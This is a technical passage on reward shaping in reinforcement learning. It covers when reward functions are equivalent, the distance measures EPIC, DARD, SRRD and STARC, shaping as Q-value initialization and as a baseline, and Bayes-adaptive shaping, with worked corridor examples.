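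Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average. Suppose steps in the corridor succeed with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent in place. Trying to move right from state 3 then has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Giving 0.8 for every such attempt, successful or not, leaves all Q-values unchanged. Changing the reward for an impossible move also counts as redistribution, since that move has probability zero.

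A change from R₁ to R₂ is optimality-preserving if some function Ψ satisfies

Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s') + γΨ(s')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. Ψ is then the optimal value function for R₂. To check this, we solve the MDP with each reward and compare the best actions in every state.

In the original corridor, the earlier bonus of 0.2 for each move to the right passes this check but changes the ranking of policies. Suppose a hesitant policy moves right with probability 0.1 in state 0 and always moves right elsewhere, while a shuttling policy moves back and forth between states 0 and 1 forever. Starting from state 0, the hesitant policy is worth 0.38 under the original reward and the shuttling policy is worth 0. The bonus reverses their order by raising these values to 0.75 and 1.05. Always moving right is still the best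 policy, worth 1.42 with the bonus.

In every environment, the last two rows of the table allow the same changes. The 1999 theorem rules out every added reward except potential-based shaping, and potential-based shaping keeps the whole ranking.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, recommend choosing the sense of equivalence to suit the use. The loosest sense, which preserves only the optimal policies, is enough for solving a fixed problem exactly. Joosten and Küfer (2022), in *Hidden Symmetries and Model Reduction in Markov Decision Processes*, use it to shrink a stock-ordering problem that repeats every day. They alter the reward without changing the optimal policies until different states become interchangeable, then merge those states and solve the smaller problem. Because a learning algorithm may stop before it finds an optimal policy, Skalse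 and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies.

### How much an object reveals about a reward

Skalse and colleagues also give a general way to compare these senses of equivalence. For any object computed from a reward, such as its Q-function or its set of optimal policies, they group together all rewards that produce the same object. They call this division of rewards the object's invariance partition. The larger the groups, the less we can infer about the reward from the object.

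Object f is no more ambiguous than object g if any two rewards in the same group under f are also in the same group under g. The partition for f then refines the partition for g, and knowing f is enough to work out g.

For a small example, suppose an agent makes one choice between A, B and C, and the run ends. Here are four possible rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| R₂ | 6 | 4 | 0 |
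| R₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R₄ | 3 | 0 | 2 |

No two of the four rewards have the same Q-function. R₁ and R₂ give the same ranking of policies, because R₂ is twice R₁, but R₃ gives a different one. For example, a policy that picks A or C with equal probability is worth 1.5 under both R₁ and R₃, which is less than B under R₁ and more than B under R₃. If we rank only the three actions and ignore mixtures, R₁, R₂ and R₃ are equivalent. All four rewards are equivalent if we compare only their optimal policy, which is "always A" in each case.

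Two rewards in the same coarser group can lead to different choices when the problem changes. If A becomes unavailable, an agent with R₄ picks C, the worst option under R₁. Gleave and colleagues use the same pattern of preferences to show why a successful rollout is weak evidence. Rewards that rank single actions the same way can also disagree. If A is replaced with a gamble that gives the reward of A or C with equal probability, the best choice is B under R₁ but the gamble under R₃. This is why, as Skalse and colleagues note, a noise-free ranking of individual runs does not always determine the optimal policies when outcomes are random.

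For full MDPs, they prove that the Q-function determines the reward up to redistribution over next states. The optimal advantages determine it up to redistribution and shaping, so they leave the reward more ambiguous than the Q-function does, but less ambiguous than the ranking of policies does. Anything computed from an object leaves the reward at least as ambiguous as the object does. Two rewards with the same Q-function therefore have the same advantages, the same ranking of policies and the same optimal policies.

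### Solving for a potential

If we know the transition probabilities, a system of linear equations can decide whether two rewards rank all policies the same way. For each state and action, we write

R̄₂(s, a) − cR̄₁(s, a) = γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s),

where R̄ is the expected reward for taking a in s. Averaging removes any redistribution, the unknown c > 0 allows for scaling, and the unknown potentials allow for shaping. Provided the agent can reach every state, the rankings agree exactly when the system has a solution. Terminal states have a potential of 0.

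In the corridor there are eight equations and five unknowns, c and Φ(0) to Φ(3). Suppose R₁ is the original reward. R₂ gives nothing for reaching the goal or for any other move to the right, and it gives −0.0729, −0.1539, −0.171 and −0.19 for moving left from states 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two rewards have no nonzero entry in common. We try c = 1 and start at the goal:

- Right from state 3: 0 − 1 = 0.9 × 0 − Φ(3), so Φ(3) = 1.
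- Right from state 2: 0 = 0.9 × 1 − Φ(2), so Φ(2) = 0.9.
- In the same way, Φ(1) = 0.81 and Φ(0) = 0.729.

We can now use the four moves to the left as checks. From state 3, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, as required. The other three also agree, so the rewards are equivalent, and the potential that links them is V∗.

Now let R₂ be the original reward plus 0.2 for each move to the right. Both rewards are zero for every move to the left. In state 0, where "left" leaves the agent in place, the equation is 0 = 0.9Φ(0) − Φ(0), so Φ(0) = 0. The equations for moving left from states 1, 2 and 3 then make those potentials zero too. But then the equation for moving right from state 2 becomes 0.2 = 0 for every value of c, because R₁ is zero for that move. The two rewards rank policies differently, as we already saw with the hesitant and shuttling policies.

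To test whether two rewards are equivalent in every environment, we need a separate equation for each combination of state, action and next state, including moves that are impossible in the current environment. The corridor has 40 such combinations that start outside the goal, and only eight of them can occur.

Jenner and Gleave apply the same idea to larger problems. They represent Φ with a neural network and train it to make the shaped reward as simple as possible, for instance by minimizing its average absolute value. In a ten-by-ten grid, they started with a reward of 1 at the goal and added various kinds of shaping, including some from random potentials. Their method recovered a reward close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons stayed noisy after the same treatment. Jenner and Gleave take this as a sign that those rewards contained errors and were not just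 shaped versions of the true reward.

### Shaping as a gradient

Potential shaping resembles a conservative force in physics, whose work depends only on where a path starts and ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this resemblance exact by treating states as points in a graph and allowed moves as arrows between them. A potential Φ assigns a number to each point, and a reward assigns a number to each arrow. The discounted gradient of Φ is the shaping reward, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and the discounted sum of rewards along a path is the return.

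A reward F is conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return. Every conservative reward is a shaping reward. To prove this, let g(s) be the common return from s. For any possible transition (s, a, s'), g(s) = F(s, a, s') + γg(s'), so F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with Φ = −g.

A diamond is a pair of two-step routes with the same start and the same end, and its curl is the difference between their discounted rewards. Shaping always has zero curl, so a single diamond with nonzero curl rules it out. In the corridor, an agent in state 1 can go right and come back, or go left and come back. The 0.2 bonus adds 0.2 on the first route and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 on the second. The curl is 0.02, so the bonus is not shaping.

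Zero curl doesn't prove that a reward is shaping unless we can complete any two moves from the same state into a diamond. The corridor fails this condition at state 3, because a path that reaches the goal can't rejoin one that moves left. If we change the goal's reward from 1 to −1, every diamond still has zero curl, yet the agent should now avoid the goal. Solving the linear system reveals this change, because its only solution has c = −1.

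Jenner and colleagues also strengthened the 1999 theorem. The original proof assumes that any state can lead to any other. Theirs assumes only that if one state can lead to two different states, different actions can produce those two moves. Many grid worlds with uncertain walls or noise meet this condition, and so does the corridor. A designer who knows which moves are possible, but not the task reward or the exact probabilities, is therefore still limited to potential-based shaping.

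Their last result gives each group of rewards that differ by shaping a canonical form, which is the reward in the group with the smallest weighted sum of squares over the allowed moves. Two rewards differ by shaping exactly when they have the same canonical form. If they don't, we can measure how far apart the forms are.

### Distances that ignore shaping

A learned reward almost never passes an exact test, so a measure of distance is more useful. Gleave and colleagues introduced EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It uses a different canonical form:

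C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where E is an average over an action A and two independent states S and S', all random. Write m(s) for the average reward for going from s to a random state. The formula then adds γm(s') − m(s) to the reward and subtracts a constant. If someone shapes R with a potential Φ, m(s) falls by Φ(s), apart from a constant, and the shaping cancels.

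EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't change when either reward is multiplied by a positive constant.

Gleave and colleagues tested this distance between rewards in a simulated maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned four rewards from data and trained agents on each. Measured with coverage from random actions, two of the learned rewards were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and the other two were at 0.57 and 0.78. Agents trained on the closer two had true returns of −5.5 and −5.6, compared with −5.2 for an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on the other two had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

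They also compared two rewards in a small grid and found a distance of 0.27, although both rewards have the same optimal policy when moves never fail. If the agent can slip, one reward makes a detour around a cliff worthwhile and the other does not. A rollout in the grid without slipping would not have shown this difference.

EPIC averages over random pairs of states, and many of those pairs are impossible moves. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward has arbitrary values there, since no robot in the training data ever teleported across a room. Their distance, DARD, uses a model of the environment:

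C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')],

where S' is now a state that can follow s, and S'' is one that can follow s'. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

In the first environment Wulfe and colleagues tested, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. One learned reward had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward but a DARD distance of only 0.028, and the agent trained on it did at least as well as one trained on the true reward. In a robot-arm task, a reward that led to a return of 33 was slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than one that led to a return of 82. Under DARD, the reward that led to the higher return was closer. However, they also found that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves all have nearly the same reward, as happens when time steps are short and the reward is based on distance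 to a goal.

DARD can still use the rewards of some impossible moves. Its last term pairs a state that can follow s with one that can follow s', and there may be no move between them. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues give an example with three states in a fixed loop, where actions make no difference, and two rewards that are zero on every possible move can still have a positive DARD distance.

A further problem is that EPIC's canonical reward can vary with shaping when transitions are missing from the sample. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) calculated the canonical reward for one transition among eight states, using 1,000 random shapings of the same reward. The result was always the same when the sample contained every transition, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with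 77% missing. Their distance, SRRD, adds four averages to the canonical form so that most of the terms use transitions that the data are likely to contain.

On a 20-by-20 grid where the agent could only step to neighbouring cells, the data covered less than 10% of all conceivable moves. EPIC did little better than a plain correlation with no canonical form, while SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of zero. Another test used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from, across seven domains with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The worst-case error from leftover shaping also has a smaller proven upper bound for SRRD than for the other two, though this does not guarantee a smaller error in every case. The proof assumes that both samples contain the same moves and include almost all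 the moves that follow the environment's transitions.

### A distance for the ranking of policies

EPIC, DARD and SRRD remove shaping and scale, but not redistribution. They can therefore separate two rewards that rank every policy the same way in the environment at hand. The distances in *STARC*, or Standardised Reward Comparison, remove all three. One suitable canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s') = Σ_s'' T(s'' | s, a) [R(s, a, s'') − V^π(s) + γV^π(s'')],

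for any fixed policy π. This is the advantage of action a under π. The second step divides the result by its size, which removes the scale, and the third measures the distance between the two results.

For the corridor, let π be "always right". The advantage of "right" is then zero in every state, so we need only the advantages of "left". Half the straight-line distance between the results ranges from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking.

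| Reward | Advantage of "left" in states 0, 1, 2 and 3 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original, or twice the original | −0.073, −0.154, −0.171, −0.19 (twice these if doubled) | 0 |
| Penalties for "left", nothing at the goal | −0.073, −0.154, −0.171, −0.19 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.2 for each move right | −0.142, −0.077, −0.063, −0.048 | 0.34 |
| Bonus of 0.5 for each move right | −0.245, 0.039, 0.099, 0.165 | 0.83 |
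| Goal worth −1 | 0.073, 0.154, 0.171, 0.19 | 1 |

The smaller bonus keeps the optimal policy, but its distance is still 0.34 because it changes how other policies are ranked. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) puts almost all pairs of rewards near 0.5 on this scale, where they are roughly perpendicular. For the straight-line distance, the figure should be about 0.71, which is half of √2, the distance between two perpendicular vectors of length 1.

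Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁. The regret is the return under R₁ that the agent loses by switching from π₁ to π₂, and

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is a policy's expected return under R₁, d is the distance and U is a constant. A small distance therefore limits the loss as a share of everything there is to gain. The other bound runs the opposite way: for any two rewards, some pair of policies has a regret of at least a constant L times the same range and distance. In the corridor with the 0.2 bonus, switching from the hesitant policy to the shuttling one loses 0.38 out of a possible 0.729. Any distance with both bounds is zero exactly when the rankings agree, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also explains.

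To test the distances, they generated random MDPs with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. This time regret meant the loss from using an optimal policy for the wrong reward. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. The STARC correlation rose to 0.873 when the norm used sums of absolute values instead of squares.

Their test on a simulated robot arm was less encouraging. They estimated the distances from samples, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. A shaped copy of the true reward had an estimated distance of 0.90 from it instead of 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. The order is right, but the shaped copy's estimate alone could not have shown that it was equivalent. Nyanhongo and colleagues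 object that calculating V^π can take about as much computation as solving for a policy, which is the computation these distances were supposed to avoid.

### How a small distance can mislead

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward in the maze except near one spot behind the wall, where it is larger than at the goal. With coverage from random actions, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, less than half that of the best learned reward. With coverage from an expert's runs, it was below 0.0001. But an agent trained on Mirage had a true return of −30.4, about as bad as the worst learned reward. Neither kind of coverage included many visits to the spot behind the wall, but a mixture of the two did, and with that mixture the distance rose to 0.40.

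EPIC's regret bound shows what was missing. The loss from using the optimal policy for the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R₁‖ × distance / (1 − γ),

where ‖R₁‖ is the size of the original reward. K is large if either optimal policy often makes moves that the coverage distribution rarely includes. An agent trained on Mirage heads for a spot that random actions seldom reach, so K is large and the small distance guarantees very little. To use the bound, a designer has to ask where the new policy might go, which the distance alone does not show.

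Even with full coverage, the bound can be too loose to help. If we cover all 50 combinations of state, action and next state in the corridor equally, K can be as large as 50. The bound is then 8,000 times the size of the reward times the distance. An agent starting from state 0 can lose at most 0.729, so the bound is useful only if the distance is below a thousandth.

A large reward on an impossible transition can also hide a difference. Suppose two corridor rewards both give 1,000 for jumping straight from state 0 to the goal, which is impossible. One gives 1 for reaching the goal normally and the other gives −1. With equal coverage of all combinations, the correlation depends almost entirely on the jump, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.001 even though the two rewards make opposite behaviour optimal. EPIC's bound still holds, but only because the 1,000 makes ‖R₁‖ large. Skalse, Motwani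 and colleagues criticize the bound for this reason and instead compare the loss with the range of achievable returns. The impossible jump does not affect that range, and the STARC distance is 1.

STARC has the opposite weakness, since its results depend on the transition probabilities. In the corridor where steps succeed with probability 0.8, we can raise the reward for moving from state 3 to the goal from 1 to 2 and give −4 when that step fails. The expected reward is still 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the STARC distance is 0. If the probability of success falls to 0.5, the expected reward for trying becomes 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, and the agent does better to stay away from the goal.

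Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that this can happen in any MDP. If a change in the environment alters an action's outcome probabilities, a reward that was equivalent before the change can have any expected value after it. EPIC gives this pair a positive distance because it does not assume that the probabilities stay the same. A designer who expects the environment to change should therefore allow only shaping and scaling, even if a looser test is enough for the current environment.

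## What an equivalent reward tells a single learner

Solving for a potential can show that two corridor rewards have the same optimal policies, but not whether an agent that has never reached the goal would learn more from one reward than from the other, which depends on who knows the potential.

### When the learner knows the potential

Suppose the learner knows Φ and γ and sees the state before and after every move. After moving from s to s' it receives the shaped reward r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). It can calculate the last two terms, subtract them and recover r. A learner with the original reward can add them. Either learner can therefore turn its history into the one it would have had with the other reward.

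We can treat a learning algorithm as a rule that takes the whole history of states, actions and rewards and gives a probability for each next action. Let A be any algorithm for the original reward, and let A' be the algorithm that receives the shaped reward, subtracts the shaping from every reward in its history, and then does what A would do with the result. An induction over time steps shows that A' with the shaped reward behaves identically to A with the original reward.

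- Before the first move, both are in a state drawn from the same distribution and have no rewards to convert.
- If both have had the same states, actions and task rewards so far, A' recovers exactly the history that A has, so it picks each action with the same probability.
- Shaping does not affect the transition probabilities or the task's own rewards, so what happens next has the same distribution for both.

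Every sequence of states and actions is therefore equally likely under A and A'. Likewise, any algorithm that learns from the shaped reward has a matching algorithm that receives the original reward and adds the shaping. A policy also falls short of the optimum by the same amount under both rewards, so the best achievable sample complexity is the same. If the best algorithm already knows Φ, shaping cannot reduce the experience it needs.

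The argument holds only if the learner knows the shaping exactly, including its discount factor and what happens at the end of a run. The learner must also see the states. If two cells looked alike, it would not know which potential to subtract, and it might be able to infer from the shaped reward which cell it was in. Finally, the learner must be free to process its rewards before using them. An ordinary Q-learner that uses the shaped reward directly can learn at a different speed from the same Q-learner on the original reward.

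A learner that knows the shaping can subtract it from the reward even if the shaping does not have the potential form. For example, it can subtract the bonus of 0.5 for each move to the right, although that bonus changes the optimal policy.

### When only the designer knows it

Now suppose the corridor agent starts in state 2, and the goal is equally likely to be at either end. The designer knows which end has the goal and sets Φ to minus the distance to it.

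With the original reward and no other help, the agent has to walk to one end and look. It reaches the goal in two steps if it chose correctly and six if it didn't, or four on average. With the shaped reward, as before, a step towards the goal earns 1.1 and a step away earns −0.7. If the agent knows how the designer chose the potential, but not where the goal is, it learns the goal's location from its first step. It therefore reaches the goal in two or four steps in total, or three on average. If the designer shows the agent Φ, it needs only two steps.

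| What the agent has | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|
| Original reward only | 4 |
| Shaped reward, and the rule behind Φ | 3 |
| Φ itself, with either reward | 2 |

In the last row, the agent has Φ, so by the conversion argument it makes no difference which reward it receives. In the row above, the shaped reward helps because it gives the agent part of what the designer knows. A potential that the agent computes from its own experience can change how the agent uses that experience but adds no information to it.

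An agent that does not know the rule behind Φ can still benefit. A Q-learner whose table starts at zero will raise its estimate for the move that earned 1.1 and lower its estimate for the move that earned −0.7. This helps because the designer's potential happens to suit the way the algorithm uses rewards.

### A perfect, an empty and a misleading potential

The most informative potential over states is V∗. Shaping with it gives an expected reward of

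Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV∗(s')] − V∗(s) = Q∗(s, a) − V∗(s),

which is the optimal advantage. In the original corridor, this gives the reward we already compared with the task's own: 0 for every move to the right and a penalty for every move to the left, which is −0.171 in state 2. An agent that tries both moves once can pick the better one without waiting for any later reward.

The table compares this with two other potentials in state 2. Both are 0 at the goal. Elsewhere, one is 2 in every cell, and the other is minus the distance from state 0, which rewards walking away from the goal.

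| Potential | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" | Q'∗ of "right" | Q'∗ of "left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V∗ | 0 | −0.171 | 0 | −0.171 |
| 2 everywhere | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.271 |
| Minus the distance from state 0 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.729 |

In the long run "right" is better by 0.171 in all three rows, so all three potentials preserve the optimal policy. But the immediate reward is highest for "right" with V∗, the same for every action with the constant, and highest for a wrong action with the reversed distance. Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko note in *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* that wrong knowledge makes an agent take longer to learn, and that discarding all the advice was sometimes better even when only part of it was wrong. A learner that knew the designer always reversed the distance could infer the direction of the goal from the third row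 as easily as from the first.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) also reached the V∗ case in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, which studies rewards that a program learns from people's choices between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The usual method assumes that people prefer the clip with more total reward. If they instead prefer the clip that departs less from the best behaviour, the program learns the optimal advantage and then uses it as a reward. Knox and colleagues show that this mistake is harmless when the estimate is exact. The largest reward in every state is 0, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total, and a policy earns exactly 0 by always taking a move with reward 0. The discount factor no longer matters, because there is no future reward to weigh.

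An inexact advantage estimate used as a reward can make the wrong behavior optimal, even if it ranks the moves correctly in every state. Adding 0.2 to all eight advantages in the corridor leaves "right" with the higher number everywhere, but moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 then earns 0.2 and 0.01 in turn. Doing this forever from state 3 is worth about 1.0, while reaching the goal earns 0.2 and ends the run. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage directly, which avoids the problem and needs no further learning.

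Ng, Harada and Russell suggested V∗ as a potential because only the nonzero Q-values would remain to be learned. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, object that an agent cannot know beforehand which Q-values are zero. They see the benefit as being able to identify a wrong action immediately from any negative reward, without considering whether a later good outcome might make up for it. This holds on average but not for every sample. If steps in the corridor succeed with probability 0.8, V∗(3) is 0.9756. A successful step to the goal then earns 0.0244, and a failed attempt earns −0.0976. The average is 0, but an agent that judged moving right by one failed attempt would reject it.

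The difficulty is obtaining V∗. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls the idea circular for a single task, since the designer needs the solution to help the agent find it. Two other methods get the information from experience with other tasks. Zou and colleagues train on a set of related tasks to get a first guess at V∗ for a new one. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, use the value function of a task the agent has already solved. Their objective penalizes straying from a reference policy, which keeps the agent's choices partly random, but shaping still lowers every Q-value by Φ(s) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

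### Shaping as a starting table

For Q-learning, the twin algorithm is Q-learning with a different initial table. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners. Learner L starts from a table Q₀(s, a) and receives rewards shaped by the potential Φ, while learner L' starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives the original rewards. If both experience the same transitions and use the same learning rate, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

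The proof is by induction. Write D(s, a) and D'(s, a) for the total change in each table since the start:

Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + D(s, a)

Q'(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) + D'(s, a)

Before the first update, D and D' are both zero. Suppose they are still equal when the learners move from s to s' with task reward r. The error that L' uses for its update is

r + γ max_a' [Q₀(s', a') + Φ(s') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − D(s, a).

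Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so we can take it out of the maximum:

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max_a' [Q₀(s', a') + D(s', a')] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a).

This is the same error that L uses, with the shaping reward in its usual place. Both learners multiply the error by α and add the result to the same entry, so D and D' remain equal.

For example, suppose L starts with a table of zeros, with the distance potential and α = 0.5. When L moves right from state 2, it receives 1.1 and raises its entry from 0 to 0.55. L' starts with −2 in state 2 and −1 in state 3. For the same move, its error is 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1, so its entry rises from −2 to −1.45. The entries still differ by Φ(2) = −2.

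So far the theorem assumes that both learners make the same moves. Apart from chance differences, they will if they choose actions by the differences between Q-values in a state, because Φ(s) raises all of those values equally. Wiewiora calls such rules advantage-based. They include always taking the best action, taking it except for occasional random moves (ε-greedy), and the softmax rule, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. A rule that made the probability proportional to the Q-value itself would not be advantage-based. With values of 0.9 and 0.729, it would pick "right" 55% of the time, but only 52% if both values were higher by 2.

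The theorem also covers Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that updates towards the value of the action it actually takes next. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks. Training a network to output Φ before learning begins changes its weights, and so changes how it responds to later updates. The equivalence holds if the designer skips this training and adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, because the error and its gradient are then the same as with shaping.

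The constant potential shows that shaping can change learning without supplying any information about the task, so faster learning does not prove that a potential contained such information. By the theorem, a potential of 2 has the same effect as a table that starts at 2. At α = 1, a move that earns nothing lowers its own entry from 2 to 1.8, while the untried move in that state stays at 2. The agent therefore tries the other move next time and works its way through the corridor. Wiewiora cites results that, when moves never fail, a learner with such optimistic values finds the goal in a time polynomial in the number of states and actions. If the initial values are too low, the time can be exponential.

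Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the initial Q-values can also keep a perfect potential from helping. If every Q-value starts at q, an action's first update raises its value only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)q. With Φ = V∗ in the corridor, "right" earns 0 and "left" earns between −0.0729 and −0.19. For any q between −0.729 and 0, the first update therefore raises the value of "right" and lowers the value of "left" in every state. If q = 1, both moves look worse after one trial, so the agent has to try each of them. If q = −1, the threshold is −0.1, so walking into the wall in state 0 looks better after one trial, and a greedy agent keeps doing it. In Müller and Kudenko's 25-by-25 grid, Q-learners that started at 1 or −1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

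They suggest adding a constant to the potential of every nonterminal state, which has the same effect as moving q. This is useful with neural networks, whose initial outputs are hard to set. But terminal states must keep a potential of 0, so the constant also changes the reward for ending a run. Early in training, this can draw the agent towards any terminal state or push it away from all of them.

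Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that no starting table can reproduce a potential that changes during training. Suppose all potentials and both tables start at 0, and the designer later raises Φ(2) to 1. When L next moves right from state 1, it receives 0.9, and with α = 1 its entry for "right" becomes 0.9. L' receives nothing, so its entry stays at 0. L now prefers "right" in state 1, while L' has no preference, because a table filled in before training cannot include a later change. The conversion argument still applies, since a learner that knows the potential at each step can subtract it, but the twin is no longer a Q-learner with a different starting table.

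### Shaping as a baseline

Policy-gradient methods have no table of Q-values to initialize. In the basic version, each visit to a state s contributes

∇log π(a | s) × G

to the update, where a is the action taken, G is the return from that point on, and the gradient ∇ is over the policy's parameters. As long as the potential is 0 at the end of a run, shaping changes the return from G to G − Φ(s). On average, the extra term contributes

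Σ_a π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) Φ(s) = Φ(s) Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Φ(s) therefore acts as a baseline, the usual name for such a quantity, and affects only the noise in the updates. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same identity, without discounting, for a reward made from the log-probabilities of a model trained on demonstrations. That reward has the baseline built in, so the method does not need to learn one separately.

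In state 2 again, suppose one parameter controls the probability of moving right, which is currently one half. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for "right" and −0.5 for "left". If the agent always goes right afterwards, the return is 0.9 for "right" and 0.729 for "left".

| Φ(2) | Contribution after "right" | Contribution after "left" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
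| 0 (no shaping) | 0.45 | −0.3645 | 0.043 | 0.407 |
| 0.8145 (the policy's own value) | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0 |
| 0.9 (V∗) | 0 | 0.0855 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 2 (constant) | −0.55 | 0.6355 | 0.043 | 0.593 |
| −2 (distance to the goal, or its reverse) | 1.45 | −1.3645 | 0.043 | 1.407 |

The last row applies to both the helpful distance potential and the misleading one, because both are −2 in state 2. They differ only in the potentials of the neighbouring cells, which cancel from the return, so the hint about which way to go is lost. Both potentials make the updates more than three times as noisy as they are without shaping.

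*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that shaping does not change the expected update and can increase its variance, and lists this among the limitations of potential-based shaping. Even V∗ can be a poor baseline early in training. If the current policy rarely reaches the goal and both moves from state 2 have a return of about 0.1, subtracting V∗(2) = 0.9 raises the update's standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.4.

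Many practical methods do not use the full return, and there the hint can come back. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, shape the reward with an estimate V of the policy's value function, then add up the shaped rewards with a steeper discount:

Σ_l (γλ)^l [r_{t+l} + γV(s_{t+l+1}) − V(s_{t+l})], with λ between 0 and 1.

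At λ = 1 this is the return minus a baseline. At λ = 0 it is the next shaped reward alone, which is much less noisy but gives the wrong average update if V is wrong. When a designer's potential replaces V at λ = 0, the average update in state 2 is 0.45 with the distance potential and −0.45 with its reverse, compared with a correct value of 0.043. Both updates are about ten times the correct size, and the second pushes the policy in the wrong direction. To use the potential as guidance, a method has to give up the guarantee that shaping leaves the average update unchanged.

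### Including what the learner knows in the state

The cases so far concern particular algorithms. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study how shaping affects the best possible learner. They use a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which the agent does not know which MDP it is in but has a prior probability for each candidate. The state of the BAMDP is a pair ⟨s, h⟩, where s is the physical state and h is the full history, which determines the agent's current beliefs. A learning algorithm is a policy for the BAMDP. The best one has the highest expected return over the whole time it spends learning, so it explores exactly when it expects the information to increase later return by more than the return it gives up to explore.

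Let V̄∗(s, h) be the value of such a state, and let h₀ be the history before the agent has learned anything. Lidayan and colleagues split this value into two parts:

V̄∗(s, h) = [V̄∗(s, h) − V̄∗(s, h₀)] + V̄∗(s, h₀).

The part in brackets is the value of information, which is how much more the agent can expect from s because of what it has learned. The rest is the value of opportunity, which is what being in s would be worth under the original beliefs.

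We can compute both for the corridor with the goal at an unknown end. With no information, state 2 is worth 0.745, the average of 0.9 for a correct first guess and 0.9⁵ = 0.590 for a wrong one. An agent that has visited state 4 and found it empty knows that the goal is in state 0, so state 2 is worth 0.9 to it, and the value of its information there is 0.155. In state 3, the same information has a value of −0.018. State 3 is worth 0.828 without the information, because a possible goal is one step away, and 0.81 with it, because the agent knows that the goal is three steps away.

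This split helps explain why different added rewards work. A bonus for being near a known goal concerns opportunity and helps a learner whose initial estimates are too low near that goal. A bonus for visiting new states concerns information, which common algorithms don't otherwise account for. The best learner already accounts for both parts, so it needs neither bonus.

Lidayan and colleagues then extend the 1999 theorem to this setting. An added reward is certain to preserve the best learning algorithm, whatever the prior, exactly when it has the form

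F = γφ(h_{t+1}) − φ(h_t),

where the potential φ may depend on the entire history. The sum telescopes to −φ(h₀), as before. For any other added reward they construct a task in which the best algorithm changes. Ordinary potentials over physical states are a special case, so ordinary shaping preserves optimal learning as well as optimal policies.

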